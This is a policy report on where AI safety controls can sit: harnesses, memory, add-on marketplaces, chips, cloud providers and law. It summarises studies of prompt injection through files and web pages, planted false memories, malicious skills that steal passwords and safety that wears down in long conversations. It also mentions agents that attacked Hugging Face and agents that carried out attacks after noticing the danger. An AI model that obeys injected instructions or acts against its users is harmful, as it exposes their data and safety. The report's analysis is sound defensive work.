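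Feng and colleagues turned off the approval steps in Codex and the permission checks in Claude Code. Their figures show how these combinations behave without those protections, which is how some people run them, but don't measure how safe the products are with all their protections on.

In *HarnessRisk*, Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026) found a similar spread in other agent work, such as handling messages, payments and settings. They hid hostile instructions in the files and web pages that agents had to read. GLM-5.2 carried out the attacker's aim in 55 per cent of runs in OpenClaw and 13 per cent in Nanobot, another harness. It explicitly identified the danger in 92 per cent of the OpenClaw runs, so in at least 47 per cent it must have identified the danger and still carried out the attacker's aim. A harness could catch many of those cases by holding the next action whenever the model raises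 a warning.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) offers evidence on the other side. The study used 60,112 scored answers from six leading models, which were questioned directly and through three scaffolds (another word for harnesses). Two of the scaffolds changed average safety by less than two percentage points. The third lowered it by 7.3 points, largely because it split up multiple-choice questions and lost the answer options. The type of scaffold explained only 0.5 per cent of the variation in results.

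These tests measured bias, truthfulness, flattery and needless refusals in models that only answered questions and had nothing to delete, order or publish. The two sets of results are consistent if the harness matters mainly when a model can act. Even in Gringras's tests, the averages hide large differences between models. On flattery, the third scaffold made Claude Opus 4.6 worse by 16.8 points and Llama 4 better by 18.8.

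### Patterns that no single message shows

A student asking for help with coursework might mention bad sleep in one message, a poor appetite in another and missed classes a week later. Each remark is ordinary, but together they are a reason for concern. A classifier that checks one message at a time will miss the connection. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes conversations that gradually become dangerous even though every message passes its own check. Repetition also strengthens the evidence. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) analysed 6,237 chatbot replies from 705 conversations and found that warning signs tended to recur from one reply to the next. A single flagged reply was poor evidence of harm, but repeated flags revealed a pattern.

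*Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested whether models notice cues about depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. Three community mental health support workers helped write nine scenarios and decided what a good reply to each would be. Every scenario used the same everyday 21-turn conversation, with five cues from the user either together in the last message or spread across the conversation.

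Replies from DeepSeek V4, GPT-5.5, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4.3 were good enough in 26 to 59 per cent of conversations when the cues came together, but in only 3 to 6 per cent when they were scattered. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 did much better, with 68 to 97 per cent and 59 to 87 per cent. The standard for a good enough reply can't explain the gap, because it was the same for both versions. Other professionals might have set a different standard, since clinicians often disagree about the right reply.

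The models had access to the scattered cues throughout but failed to connect them, so storing more of the conversation would not have helped.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short factual notes that a separate model writes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious concerns, so far suicide, self-harm and harm to others. In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant rose by 39 per cent for suicide and self-harm and by 52 per cent for harm to others. The announcement gives no starting rates, so a 50 per cent gain could mean a rise from 20 to 30 per cent or from 60 to 90. The summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes, which could affect how ChatGPT treats an innocent user in later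 chats.

OpenAI announced these summaries as part of ChatGPT. A company that rents an OpenAI model for its own chatbot would probably have to keep its own record of past conversations and write its own rules for reading it. If existing platforms end up holding the accounts and renting the models, they will be responsible for this safeguard.

### Safeguards that wear down

The model's training can also become less effective in long conversations. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". It wrote that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that breaks its rules.

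Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, measured how the safety of replies from three fairly small open-weight models declined. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pressing for harmful medical advice, such as dosing, or for information on building weapons. Another program judged whether each reply was safe. At first, 85 to 100 per cent of replies were safe, but this fell to 38 to 61 per cent by the sixth reply and 15 to 44 per cent by the fifty-first. Replies to the medical request were less often safe, ending at 15 to 28 per cent.

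The simulated user's messages became milder as the conversations went on, but the model's replies kept getting less safe. This suggests that the conversation history contributed to the decline, because it included the model's earlier concessions. However, mild messages can still pursue a harmful aim, and one automatic judge may have misread some of them.

A platform can end a session, clear the history or send the conversation elsewhere without changing the model. OpenAI has moved sensitive chats to safer models and added reminders to take breaks, according to *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*. Clearing the history removes the accumulated pressure, but also the signs of distress. A reasonable compromise is to replace the history with a short safety note that records those signs.

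### Planted memories

Attackers can also exploit an assistant's memory by hiding an instruction in a web page or document. When the assistant reads the text, it stores the instruction as a fact about the user. The attacker needs no access to the user's account, and the stored instruction can take effect long afterward.

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 700 pairs, each made up of a document and a false memory. GPT-5.5 stored the false memory up to 99.8 per cent of the time and Kimi K2.6 up to 95 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 from a set of 200 aimed at agents' actions. When a later conversation retrieved a false memory, agents did what the attacker wanted in 60 to 89 per cent of tests.

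Memory design also affects how easily an agent can be poisoned. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found the agent Hermes far easier to poison than OpenClaw. Hermes saves information more freely and loads its saved memory into every new session without checking it. Those behaviors also make an agent better at long tasks, so restricting them makes it somewhat less useful. *MemoryDojo* (2026), which compares memory systems under attack over many sessions, found that their vulnerability varied widely but none was immune.

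A fake supplier could use a brochure to plant a note in the assistant's memory saying that the clinic allows renewals without a doctor's approval. The attack works if the assistant relies on its memory to decide when to ask for approval, but fails if the approval rule is a fixed setting in the harness that the model can't edit.

### Harmless memories that cause harm

Memory can make an assistant less safe even without an attacker. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied AI office assistants, including one for a simulated medical practice, as ordinary memories accumulated. Counting mistakes over time would not have isolated the effect of memory. In a trial on old emails from the energy company Enron, violations rose even for an assistant with no memory, because the emails became more sensitive as the company neared collapse. The researchers therefore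 froze the memory at different sizes, put the same questions to each version and compared the answers with those of an assistant with no memory.

Violations caused by memory rose as the memory grew. Some came from stale information, as in the clinic's case. One assistant used an old postcode from memory even though the email it was answering contained the correction. Another had summarised two employees' severance payments, £15,000 and £25,000, as a range for European staff. It then told a third employee to expect £20,000. Deleting false memories wouldn't have prevented that answer, because every stored item was true.

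The same researchers built a monitor that checks what the assistant has retrieved before it replies. It caught 97 per cent of violations in one test and 98 per cent in another. A memory service is well placed to run such a monitor because it has access to what each request retrieves. However, a high catch rate is useful only if the monitor doesn't also block many harmless replies.

True memories can also make a dangerous request look innocent. In one example from *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026), an assistant that knew about a user's hiking mistook a harmful request for a question about campfires. Across five models and five memory systems, memory raised the rate of harmful answers by 16 to 244 per cent. The largest increase was in DeepSeek-V3.2, whose rate rose from 9 to 31 per cent. These models are now old, and newer ones may cope better. The effect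 was strongest when the memories matched the subject of the request, so a memory service could reduce it by withholding personal details when a classifier marks a request as risky.

### Who checks the add-ons?

Add-ons for agents, often called skills, are folders of written instructions, sometimes with programs included. A skill can be malicious without containing malicious code, because its instructions can tell the agent to find a file of passwords and send it somewhere. *ASTELD* (2026) points out that scanners built to examine code can miss such instructions.

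At the start of 2026, anyone with a week-old account on the programming site GitHub could publish on ClawHub, the main marketplace for OpenClaw add-ons. Apple, by contrast, makes app developers pay and prove who they are. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) reports that the security company Koi examined 2,857 add-ons and found 341 malicious ones, about 12 per cent. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), researchers had traced at least 1,184 malicious add-ons to twelve accounts by 5 February. The attackers copied the names of popular add-ons and inflated their own download counts and ratings. Checking publishers' identities would have made an attack on this scale much harder.

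ClawHub was under attack at the time, so its rate isn't typical. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a wider study of 98,380 add-ons from public registries, which confirmed malicious behaviour in 157, or 0.16 per cent. That is a minimum, since it leaves out anything the study couldn't confirm.

Marketplace scanning misses many malicious add-ons. *MalSkills* (2026) reports finding 400 across seven registries, 262 of them in three registries, including ClawHub, that already had security checks.

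A clinic choosing a whole agent instead has to find out what its developer has tested. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) collects what developers have published about the safety of their agents. It marks an entry "None found" when it can't find anything public, and "None" only when it has confirmed that a safety feature doesn't exist. Developers may therefore have run tests in many of the areas marked "None found" without publishing them. Those tests would be of little use to the clinic, because it can't rely on tests it hasn't seen.

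### What the upper layers can't see or won't do

A platform that rents a model sees its tool calls but often not the reasoning behind them. Labs encrypt much of their models' reasoning, and Feng and colleagues did not run GPT models in Claude Code because OpenAI's and Anthropic's harnesses each drop the other company's hidden reasoning. In a case like Kimi K3's, a platform using a model with hidden reasoning might see only the final step, when the agent publishes the files. A lab can also update a hosted model without changing the name customers use to request it, which leaves the platform with test results for a model it no longer uses.

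Suppliers hold other information that platforms need. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that agents widen the gaps in knowledge between the model's provider, the company that builds the system and the deployer. In *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (2026), Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues matched three governance frameworks, including the EU's AI Act, to the stages of a model's life. They found that the frameworks mostly require evidence around deployment, while developers make the most consequential decisions much earlier. The clinic's platform could document every order perfectly without having any information about how the model behind those orders was trained.

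Some platforms also have a reason to keep people talking. Straight Arrow's *Why some chatbots keep talking when they’ve stopped making sense* cites research by the Center for Democracy & Technology suggesting that companies may choose certain features to hold users' attention. OpenAI denies that this is its goal. The incentive depends on how a company earns its money. A company that relies on advertising loses revenue when it reminds users to take a break, while one that charges a flat subscription pays for the computing behind every extra message.

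Close monitoring reduces users' privacy, and false alarms reduce it further. OpenAI has estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. Among a million users, it would flag 1,350 people at risk and 9,985 who are not, so 88 per cent of its alarms would be false. That may be acceptable if an alarm only makes the chatbot gentler, but not if it sends the conversation to the police. OpenAI made a similar distinction in its 2025 policy. Staff reviewed the chats of users who seemed to be planning to hurt others and could report imminent threats to the police, but OpenAI did not report self-harm cases, to respect users' privacy.

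None of these controls apply to a person who runs OpenClaw with an open-weight model on a home computer. That person chooses the permissions, keeps the logs and can delete both. Someone planning a crime can use this setup to avoid every control in this layer. Many hobbyists who only wanted a cheaper or more private assistant lose the same protections unintentionally.

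## What can chip makers and cloud providers enforce?

Even a hobbyist who runs an open-weight model at home needs a chip. Governments like to regulate chips because chips are physical goods from very few suppliers. People can't copy a chip as they can a model's weights, and Curl and Rozenshtein note that nobody else can use a chip while one customer is fully using it. Computing power is also easy to count, and a purchase large enough to train a frontier model is hard to hide.

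Cloud companies see more of their customers' chip use than chip makers do. They charge by use, so they already record each customer's chip-hours and energy. They can also close an account immediately, whereas a chip maker that stops selling to a customer can't switch off the chips it has already delivered.

| Control | What the company can see | What it can't see | Position in the United States, early December 2026 |
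|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Buyer, type and number of chips, declared destination | Later resale, and what the chips compute | In force, with bills pending to tighten them |
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Who is using it, and for what | Not required by law, though a bill is pending |
| Reports of large training runs | Size and length of the job | What the model will be able to do | Biden-era order rescinded |
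| Customer identification by cloud companies | Name, owner, headquarters, volume | Purpose and content | Required for some overseas data centres since 19 November |
| Terms of use at hosts of open-weight models | The account, and sometimes the requests | Anything run elsewhere | Private contracts |

### Who gets the chips

Since 2022 the United States has required licences for sales of certain advanced chips to China. It loosened the rule in December 2025, when President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with 25 per cent of the proceeds going to the US government. Officials have considered applications for those licences case by case since January 2026, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

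Congress may soon tighten the policy again. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes three bills that congressional leaders have agreed to attach to the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad. The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chip-making machines and require companies such as ASML to get American permission to service restricted machines already in China. Servicing gives a supplier some control after the sale, as supplying catalysts did for inventors of refining processes. None of the bills had become law by 4 December.

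Export controls apply when somebody ships a chip, but the chip can be moved again afterwards. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Chips pass through computer makers, data centres and cloud companies, so Nvidia may not know where they end up. When Nvidia inspected the data centres of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, it got the impression that Megaspeed didn't want it to look at some of the boxes. The inspections raised enough doubt that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but they didn't establish where the chips had gone. Huang still testified that he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China.

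### Checking where a chip is

A chip can help prove its location. A server at a known place sends it a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip less than 1,000 kilometres away. A chip in Guangzhou, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server there. A slow reply proves less, because network congestion also causes delays, and a chip that doesn't reply at all might be in China or switched off.

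*Tracking AI Chips*, a paper from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, concludes that such a system is affordable and would give inspectors useful leads. But CSET's researchers think the system's shortcomings have received too little attention. They recommend making one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however often it changes hands, and having a certified third party run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest.

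The industry's own statements support that last recommendation. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review. Foster has nothing in writing and Nvidia did not comment. But on 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers verify the location of their chips for government audits. The tool then covered just over 100,000 chips.

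The Chip Security Act may not require anything as strict. The version a House committee passed in March would let the Commerce Department accept "periodic" on-site audits instead of electronic checks. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) argues that an owner who can predict an inspection can move the chips first. The department would also have up to a year to impose the requirement, which is longer than open-weight models have recently taken to catch up with closed ones.

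Location checks don't reveal who is using a chip. A chip in a Malaysian data centre would pass the check even if a Chinese company was renting it.

### Who rents the chips

On 19 November 2026 the United States moved to close that gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to overseas data centres that provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. Data centres must investigate their customers and those customers' indirect owners. The bureau also now requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion, with an exception for American companies.

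The main requirement applies above 12 million units of total processing performance. This official measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that chips in linked data centres count together, and that the requirement also covers data centres that take on Chinese customers after receiving their chips. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

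Earlier attempts to identify cloud customers were broader but less firmly established. President Trump ordered checks on foreign customers in 2021, and President Biden added reporting requirements for AI in 2023. In 2024 the bureau proposed that cloud companies and their clients report on frontier model development, including safety test results. Biden's order also required owners of large computing clusters to report the clusters' location and capacity, until Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Some researchers would go further and require a government licence for the largest training runs, an idea that Curl and Rozenshtein consider speculative.

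A cloud company's records show who a customer is and how much computing it uses, but not what the computing is for. The November rule exempts commercial recommender systems, so somebody has to establish whether a customer's chips are recommending products in an online shop or training a language model. The pattern of traffic between chips may offer clues, but otherwise the cloud company must trust the customer or inspect the work. Billing records would probably not have exposed the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face either, because a lab that runs large tests is an ordinary customer.

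### Training a model and running one

Controls on computing can stop a model from being trained or from being run. Training takes a large cluster for months, and a government can deny the developer access to one. Running the trained model also takes chips, and whoever owns those machines can refuse to run it. Once a developer has released an open-weight model, only the second kind of control still works, and only on rented machines.

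Training and running a model need very different amounts of hardware. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, has about 180 gigabytes of memory and can do about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Its total processing performance is therefore 4,500 × 8 = 36,000, so the November threshold equals about 330 of these chips. The figures that follow are round assumptions, accurate only to an order of magnitude.

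Suppose training a frontier model takes 10²⁷ operations, and each chip completes 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, which is under a quarter of its top speed. The job then takes 10¹² chip-seconds, or about 130,000 chips working for 90 days. That is more chips than Nvidia's location tool covered worldwide when Nvidia reported the tool's coverage.

An open-weight model with a trillion parameters, 50 billion of them used for each token, takes up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, so it fits on one server with eight B200s. If each chip produces 1,000 tokens a second, a million people who each generate 20,000 tokens a day need about 230 chips on average, and perhaps 700 at the busiest time. One person needs only that server, or a few linked desktop computers if speed doesn't matter.

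| Job | B200 chips | Compared with the November threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Train a frontier model in 90 days | 130,000 | Nearly 400 times as many |
| Serve a large open-weight model to a million people | 230 to 700 | 0.7 to 2 times as many |
| Run the same model for one person | 8 | About one-fortieth |

The threshold works much better for training than for use. Chips that train a model together have to exchange results constantly, so the job is hard to spread over unconnected sites. A company that serves a model can divide its users among several data centres and keep each centre below the threshold, because one user's conversation doesn't depend on another's. Morrison Foerster already advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing they provide to Chinese companies.

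A rule aimed at large customers would miss someone using a single server, which is enough to do a lot of harm. A server with eight chips, each producing 1,000 tokens a second, could run 160 agents at 50 tokens a second each. The same server could retrain the model to refuse less. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, so 100 million tokens of examples would need 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, which would take roughly an hour.

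### Companies that host open-weight models

How much a cloud provider can see depends on what it sells. If a customer rents a bare server and installs the model, the provider sees the account, the volume of use and the location. If the provider runs the model itself and charges by the token, it also knows which model the customer is using and can read the requests. It can then add the classifiers and account checks that a frontier lab would use, even if the model's developer supplied none.

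Hosts' terms of use commonly forbid illegal or harmful activity and let the host suspend accounts. These are private contracts, so each host decides how hard to look for violations. The November rule doesn't change that for an American company serving Moonshot's Kimi to Americans, because the licence requirement depends on where the customer is headquartered. The rule also removed the Biden administration's January 2025 export control on certain model weights, which the government never enforced.

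Hosts could prevent some of the harm that labs can't prevent when people turn to open-weight models. In the earlier example, safeguards at the labs prevented only 18 per cent of the harm once an unguarded model worked for 90 per cent of the people who tried it. If most hosts added classifiers and the model worked for only half of the people who tried it, the share of harm prevented would rise to 52 per cent. Those who still succeeded would use their own machines or a host without classifiers.

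A single host could enforce much less, because a customer can move the same weights to a competitor in an afternoon. Hosting is also close to Bertrand's case, because every host can sell an identical model and must compete mainly on price. Careful hosts would therefore benefit from a law requiring all hosts to run checks. Platforms that offer weights for download, such as Hugging Face, have less power than hosts, because they can only stop new downloads.

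### Efficiency, Chinese chips and conflicts of interest

Limits on computing work only while dangerous abilities need a lot of it. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed to train a given model by two-thirds each year. In five to six years, a developer could train the example's frontier model while staying under the November threshold, or sooner by distilling another company's model. Faster chips alone would make no difference, since the threshold measures processing performance. The government could keep lowering the threshold, but it would have to check many more ordinary businesses. Even so, five years would be far longer than the few months Anthropic gained by restricting Mythos.

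China can also make its own chips, and American location checks wouldn't work on those. Curl and Rozenshtein report disagreement about whether export controls speed this up by encouraging Chinese investment. China's small share of the computing power added worldwide since 2022 suggests that its own chips have not yet made up for the ones it can't buy. The MATCH Act is meant to keep them from doing so by restricting the machines needed to make chips. Beijing objected in July that the American measures threatened global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

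Cloud companies can act more precisely than a chip ban can, because they can suspend a single customer and restore the account if they made a mistake. Curl and Rozenshtein think chip controls work best where a malicious actor's access to an advanced capability is dangerous in any context. Such controls are a poor fit for the clinic's outdated prescription, where the danger lies in one patient's records and the task takes very little computing power.

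More selective control requires closer monitoring of customers. Detailed tracking could expose training methods that labs treat as trade secrets. Officials who can cut off a company's computing could also use that power against businesses they dislike. Checking customers' identities and chip-hours intrudes fairly little, because cloud companies already keep those records for billing. Inspecting content would be much worse for privacy, and in the clinic's case it would show patients' messages to one more company.

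Some cloud companies also own stakes in the labs they would have to police. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. Cen and colleagues warn that investment ties can create financial dependence and conflicts of interest. A cloud company that cut off a lab it partly owned would hurt its investment and lose a large customer. It might also be too willing to act against that lab's competitors.

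Nvidia has a similar conflict over chip sales. Faisal reports that Senator Jim Banks told Huang at the December hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against Banks's earlier export bill. CSET suggests using a certified third party for location checks, and this could work for cloud records too. Cloud companies would hand over their customer and billing data, and an outside auditor would decide who had crossed the threshold.

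## Should oversight and evaluation attach to the model, the company, the finished system or the use?

A safety law could apply to somebody based on computing power, a company's research spending, what a finished product can do, or what a person does with it. Each choice gives the duty to test and supervise to a different party, and some of these duties are more likely than others to still apply after a change of model.

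### Rules triggered by the model

A lab knows roughly how much computing power a training run will need before the run begins, so a law with a computing threshold can apply before anybody has used the model. Such a law also puts the duty on a company that can afford difficult tests and whose fixes reach every product built on the model.

California nearly adopted such a rule in 2024. Its bill SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a later amendment added a minimum computing cost of $100 million. The bill would have required developers to submit plans for preventing mass casualties or damage above $500 million, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

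*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, objects that training compute is a poor measure of danger. OpenAI's o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Part of its ability came from compute it used while answering, which the threshold didn't count. Dozens of small models working together might also be as dangerous as one large model, though none of them would reach the threshold.

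It is also unclear what should count toward the threshold when a lab uses one model to write training data for another, restarts a failed run, or lets a model keep learning after release. Lawmakers could set a rule for each case, but two states might set different rules, and labs could arrange their work to stay just under the threshold. A law could instead apply to models with specified dangerous abilities, but labs would then have a reason not to look for those abilities.

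### Rules triggered by the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to companies that spend heavily on frontier research, for example more than $1 billion a year. By their count, five to ten American firms were building frontier systems in 2025. A company's budget changes more slowly than its models and is easier for legislators to follow.

They compare AI with drugs and banking. A drug's maker can't normally make it more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators approve drugs one at a time. Bad management can quickly make a bank's safe product risky, so much of banking law covers the bank as a whole. A hosted AI model is more like the bank's product, since the lab can change the model or its safeguards at any time. An open-weight model is more like the drug, except that the people who download it can modify it.

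The attack on Hugging Face is a good argument for company-based rules, because a rule triggered by a product's release would not have covered OpenAI's unreleased prototype. A company-based rule could have required OpenAI to isolate its test computers properly and to act on its staff's earlier warnings.

A company might try to split its research spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts could handle that, because banking and labour law already treat some related companies as one. They concede that they have no very good answer for dangerous abilities that spread to firms below the threshold.

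Voluntary agreements between labs have the same limitation. In November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. This would work only if few labs can reach the limit and all of them take part. If the leading labs stopped at the limit, developers outside the agreement could catch up, though perhaps more slowly than now because they would have no stronger models to copy. The agreement would then have to include those developers or it would fail.

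### Rules on the finished system

Regulators could instead require tests of the product that people use. Tests of GLM-5.3 showed that the same model can be much safer in one harness than in another. A test of the model alone also can't reveal that a clinic's assistant relies on an old medication list.

The difficulty is deciding what a system is for. A general office agent may end up screening job applicants even if its maker never intended that. Gardhouse and colleagues describe draft European Commission guidelines under which a general-purpose system would count as high-risk unless its provider excluded high-risk uses in all its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer would not be enough if other materials showed that such a use was feasible and foreseeable.

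It can also be hard to define a correct result. An agent that allocates scarce housing assistance has to balance efficiency, fairness and local policy, so a test can't simply compare its decisions with an answer key.

### Rules on use

*IEEE Spectrum*'s essay *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use* argues instead that oversight should attach to the use. Fraud is a crime whatever tool the fraudster uses, and a law against harmful uses lets labs experiment and everyone else use the same model for harmless work.

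Rules on use also have an advantage if models become interchangeable, because nobody can escape them by switching models. If the law requires a doctor to approve certain renewals, the clinic has to comply whether the router picks a frontier lab's model or an open-weight one.

Such rules work badly against harms that a court can't undo or that a user can't see coming. Someone planning a biological attack will ignore them, and punishing the attacker won't bring back the victims. A clinic has little chance of discovering that a model learned during training to deceive people.

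Rules on use can also reach trivial activities. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss HB 1709, a Texas bill that lawmakers seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that could materially affect someone's access to a job, a loan or medical care. A company that advertised a job on social media might have had to write both documents, because the site's algorithm helps decide who sees the advertisement.

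Curl and Rozenshtein suggest choosing between early and late intervention by asking how much context someone needs to recognise the harm. Sexual images of children are harmful whoever makes them and for whatever reason, so measures early in the supply chain suit them. Whether a fake picture of a politician is satire or deception depends on how people share it, so a platform can judge it better than a model's developer can. The drawback of waiting for context is that somebody, often a firm with few resources, has to monitor individual uses.

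Few harms are recognisable without context. The clinic's order for blood-pressure tablets would be right for one patient and wrong for another, so it is a clear case for rules on the system and its use. Hacking is harder to assign to a layer, because a security tester and a criminal may send the same request.

### Companies that modify someone else's model

A downstream developer can weaken a lab's safeguards by retraining a model, and can also add abilities to it. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites a study in which most of the techniques examined raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples, typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training.

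Regulating everyone who modifies a model would be impractical. Hugging Face reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models when Williams and colleagues wrote, many of them apparently altered versions of others. Williams and colleagues would first require the original developers to plan for modifications, such as by testing which changes are dangerous and screening customers who fine-tune models through the developer's service. Many of these measures are impractical for open-weight models. Developers might also respond by forbidding all modifications, which would add to their market power.

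If modified models still caused enough harm, Williams and colleagues would regulate a small group of downstream developers. The rule would apply only to companies that changed a model the law already covered and either knowingly weakened its safeguards significantly or had other reasons to believe their changes could have created an unacceptable risk. These companies would have to register and show that the risk was acceptable or that they had dealt with it.

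The clinic's supplier could avoid that rule by having its router switch from a model with safeguards to one without them. This could affect patients in the same way as removing the safeguards, but the supplier would not have modified any model. Only a rule on the finished system or its use would cover the switch.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act combines several of these approaches by placing duties on model suppliers, system suppliers and the deployers that use the systems. The strictest model duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

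| Party | Main duties | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Documentation for regulators and downstream companies | August 2025 |
| Provider of a model with systemic risk | The same, plus testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | August 2025 |
| Company that substantially modifies a model | A model provider's duties, limited to the change | August 2025 |
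| Provider of a high-risk system | Risk management, accuracy, robustness and a design that allows human oversight | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Following the instructions, assigning competent people to oversee the system and keeping logs | December 2027 or August 2028 |

White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that a law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until those dates, the Act regulates labs more closely than the companies closest to failures like the clinic's, although medical law still applies to clinics.

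The rule on modifiers misses changes that remove a safeguard using little compute. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies a model generally becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, that threshold is about 3 × 10²⁴. Retraining an open-weight model to refuse less, in the earlier example, took 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about 1/100,000 of the threshold.

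The July law also strengthened the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The office can now supervise certain systems built by the same company as the model, as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines. If labs become the platforms, one regulator could oversee both the model and the system. But if smaller platforms rent models from labs, the AI Office will supervise the model while national authorities supervise the system.

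For one kind of harm, the EU has assigned duties at several layers. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans AI systems made to produce sexual images of children, or of real people without their consent. It also bans systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. Deployers break the rule only if they use a system for that purpose. A provider that keeps control of its system through a website may have to follow up reports of misuse. The corrections required after a release depend partly on whether the system was open-source. The regulation would cover the "nudify" apps that Apple and Google missed.

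### What American law requires

California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, bases its requirements on both the model and the company. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state, and describe their risk assessments when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. They must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models.

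Curl and Rozenshtein note that California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million when a developer fails to report incidents or follow its own framework. Anthropic spent that much on computing and infrastructure about every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so the publicity a penalty would bring matters more than its cost.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Both states' laws are about catastrophes, so neither would cover a clinic's wrong prescription.

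The federal government has tried to limit state laws on AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal state laws, but Congress can override them. If Congress did so without passing its own version, frontier labs would lose their reporting duties, even though only they can report on their unreleased models.

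### How a weak rule can reduce safety

A rule on one layer can change what companies do in another. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study this with a model of two companies. A developer trains a general-purpose AI and brings its safety to a level β₀. A specialist then adapts it for a particular job and raises safety to β₁. The product earns revenue of rβ₁, so a safer product earns more, and the developer gets a share δ of it. Their payoffs are:

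developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

The numbers c₀ and c₁ measure how expensive safety is for each company. Because the cost rises with the square of the improvement, each further step of the same size costs more than the last.

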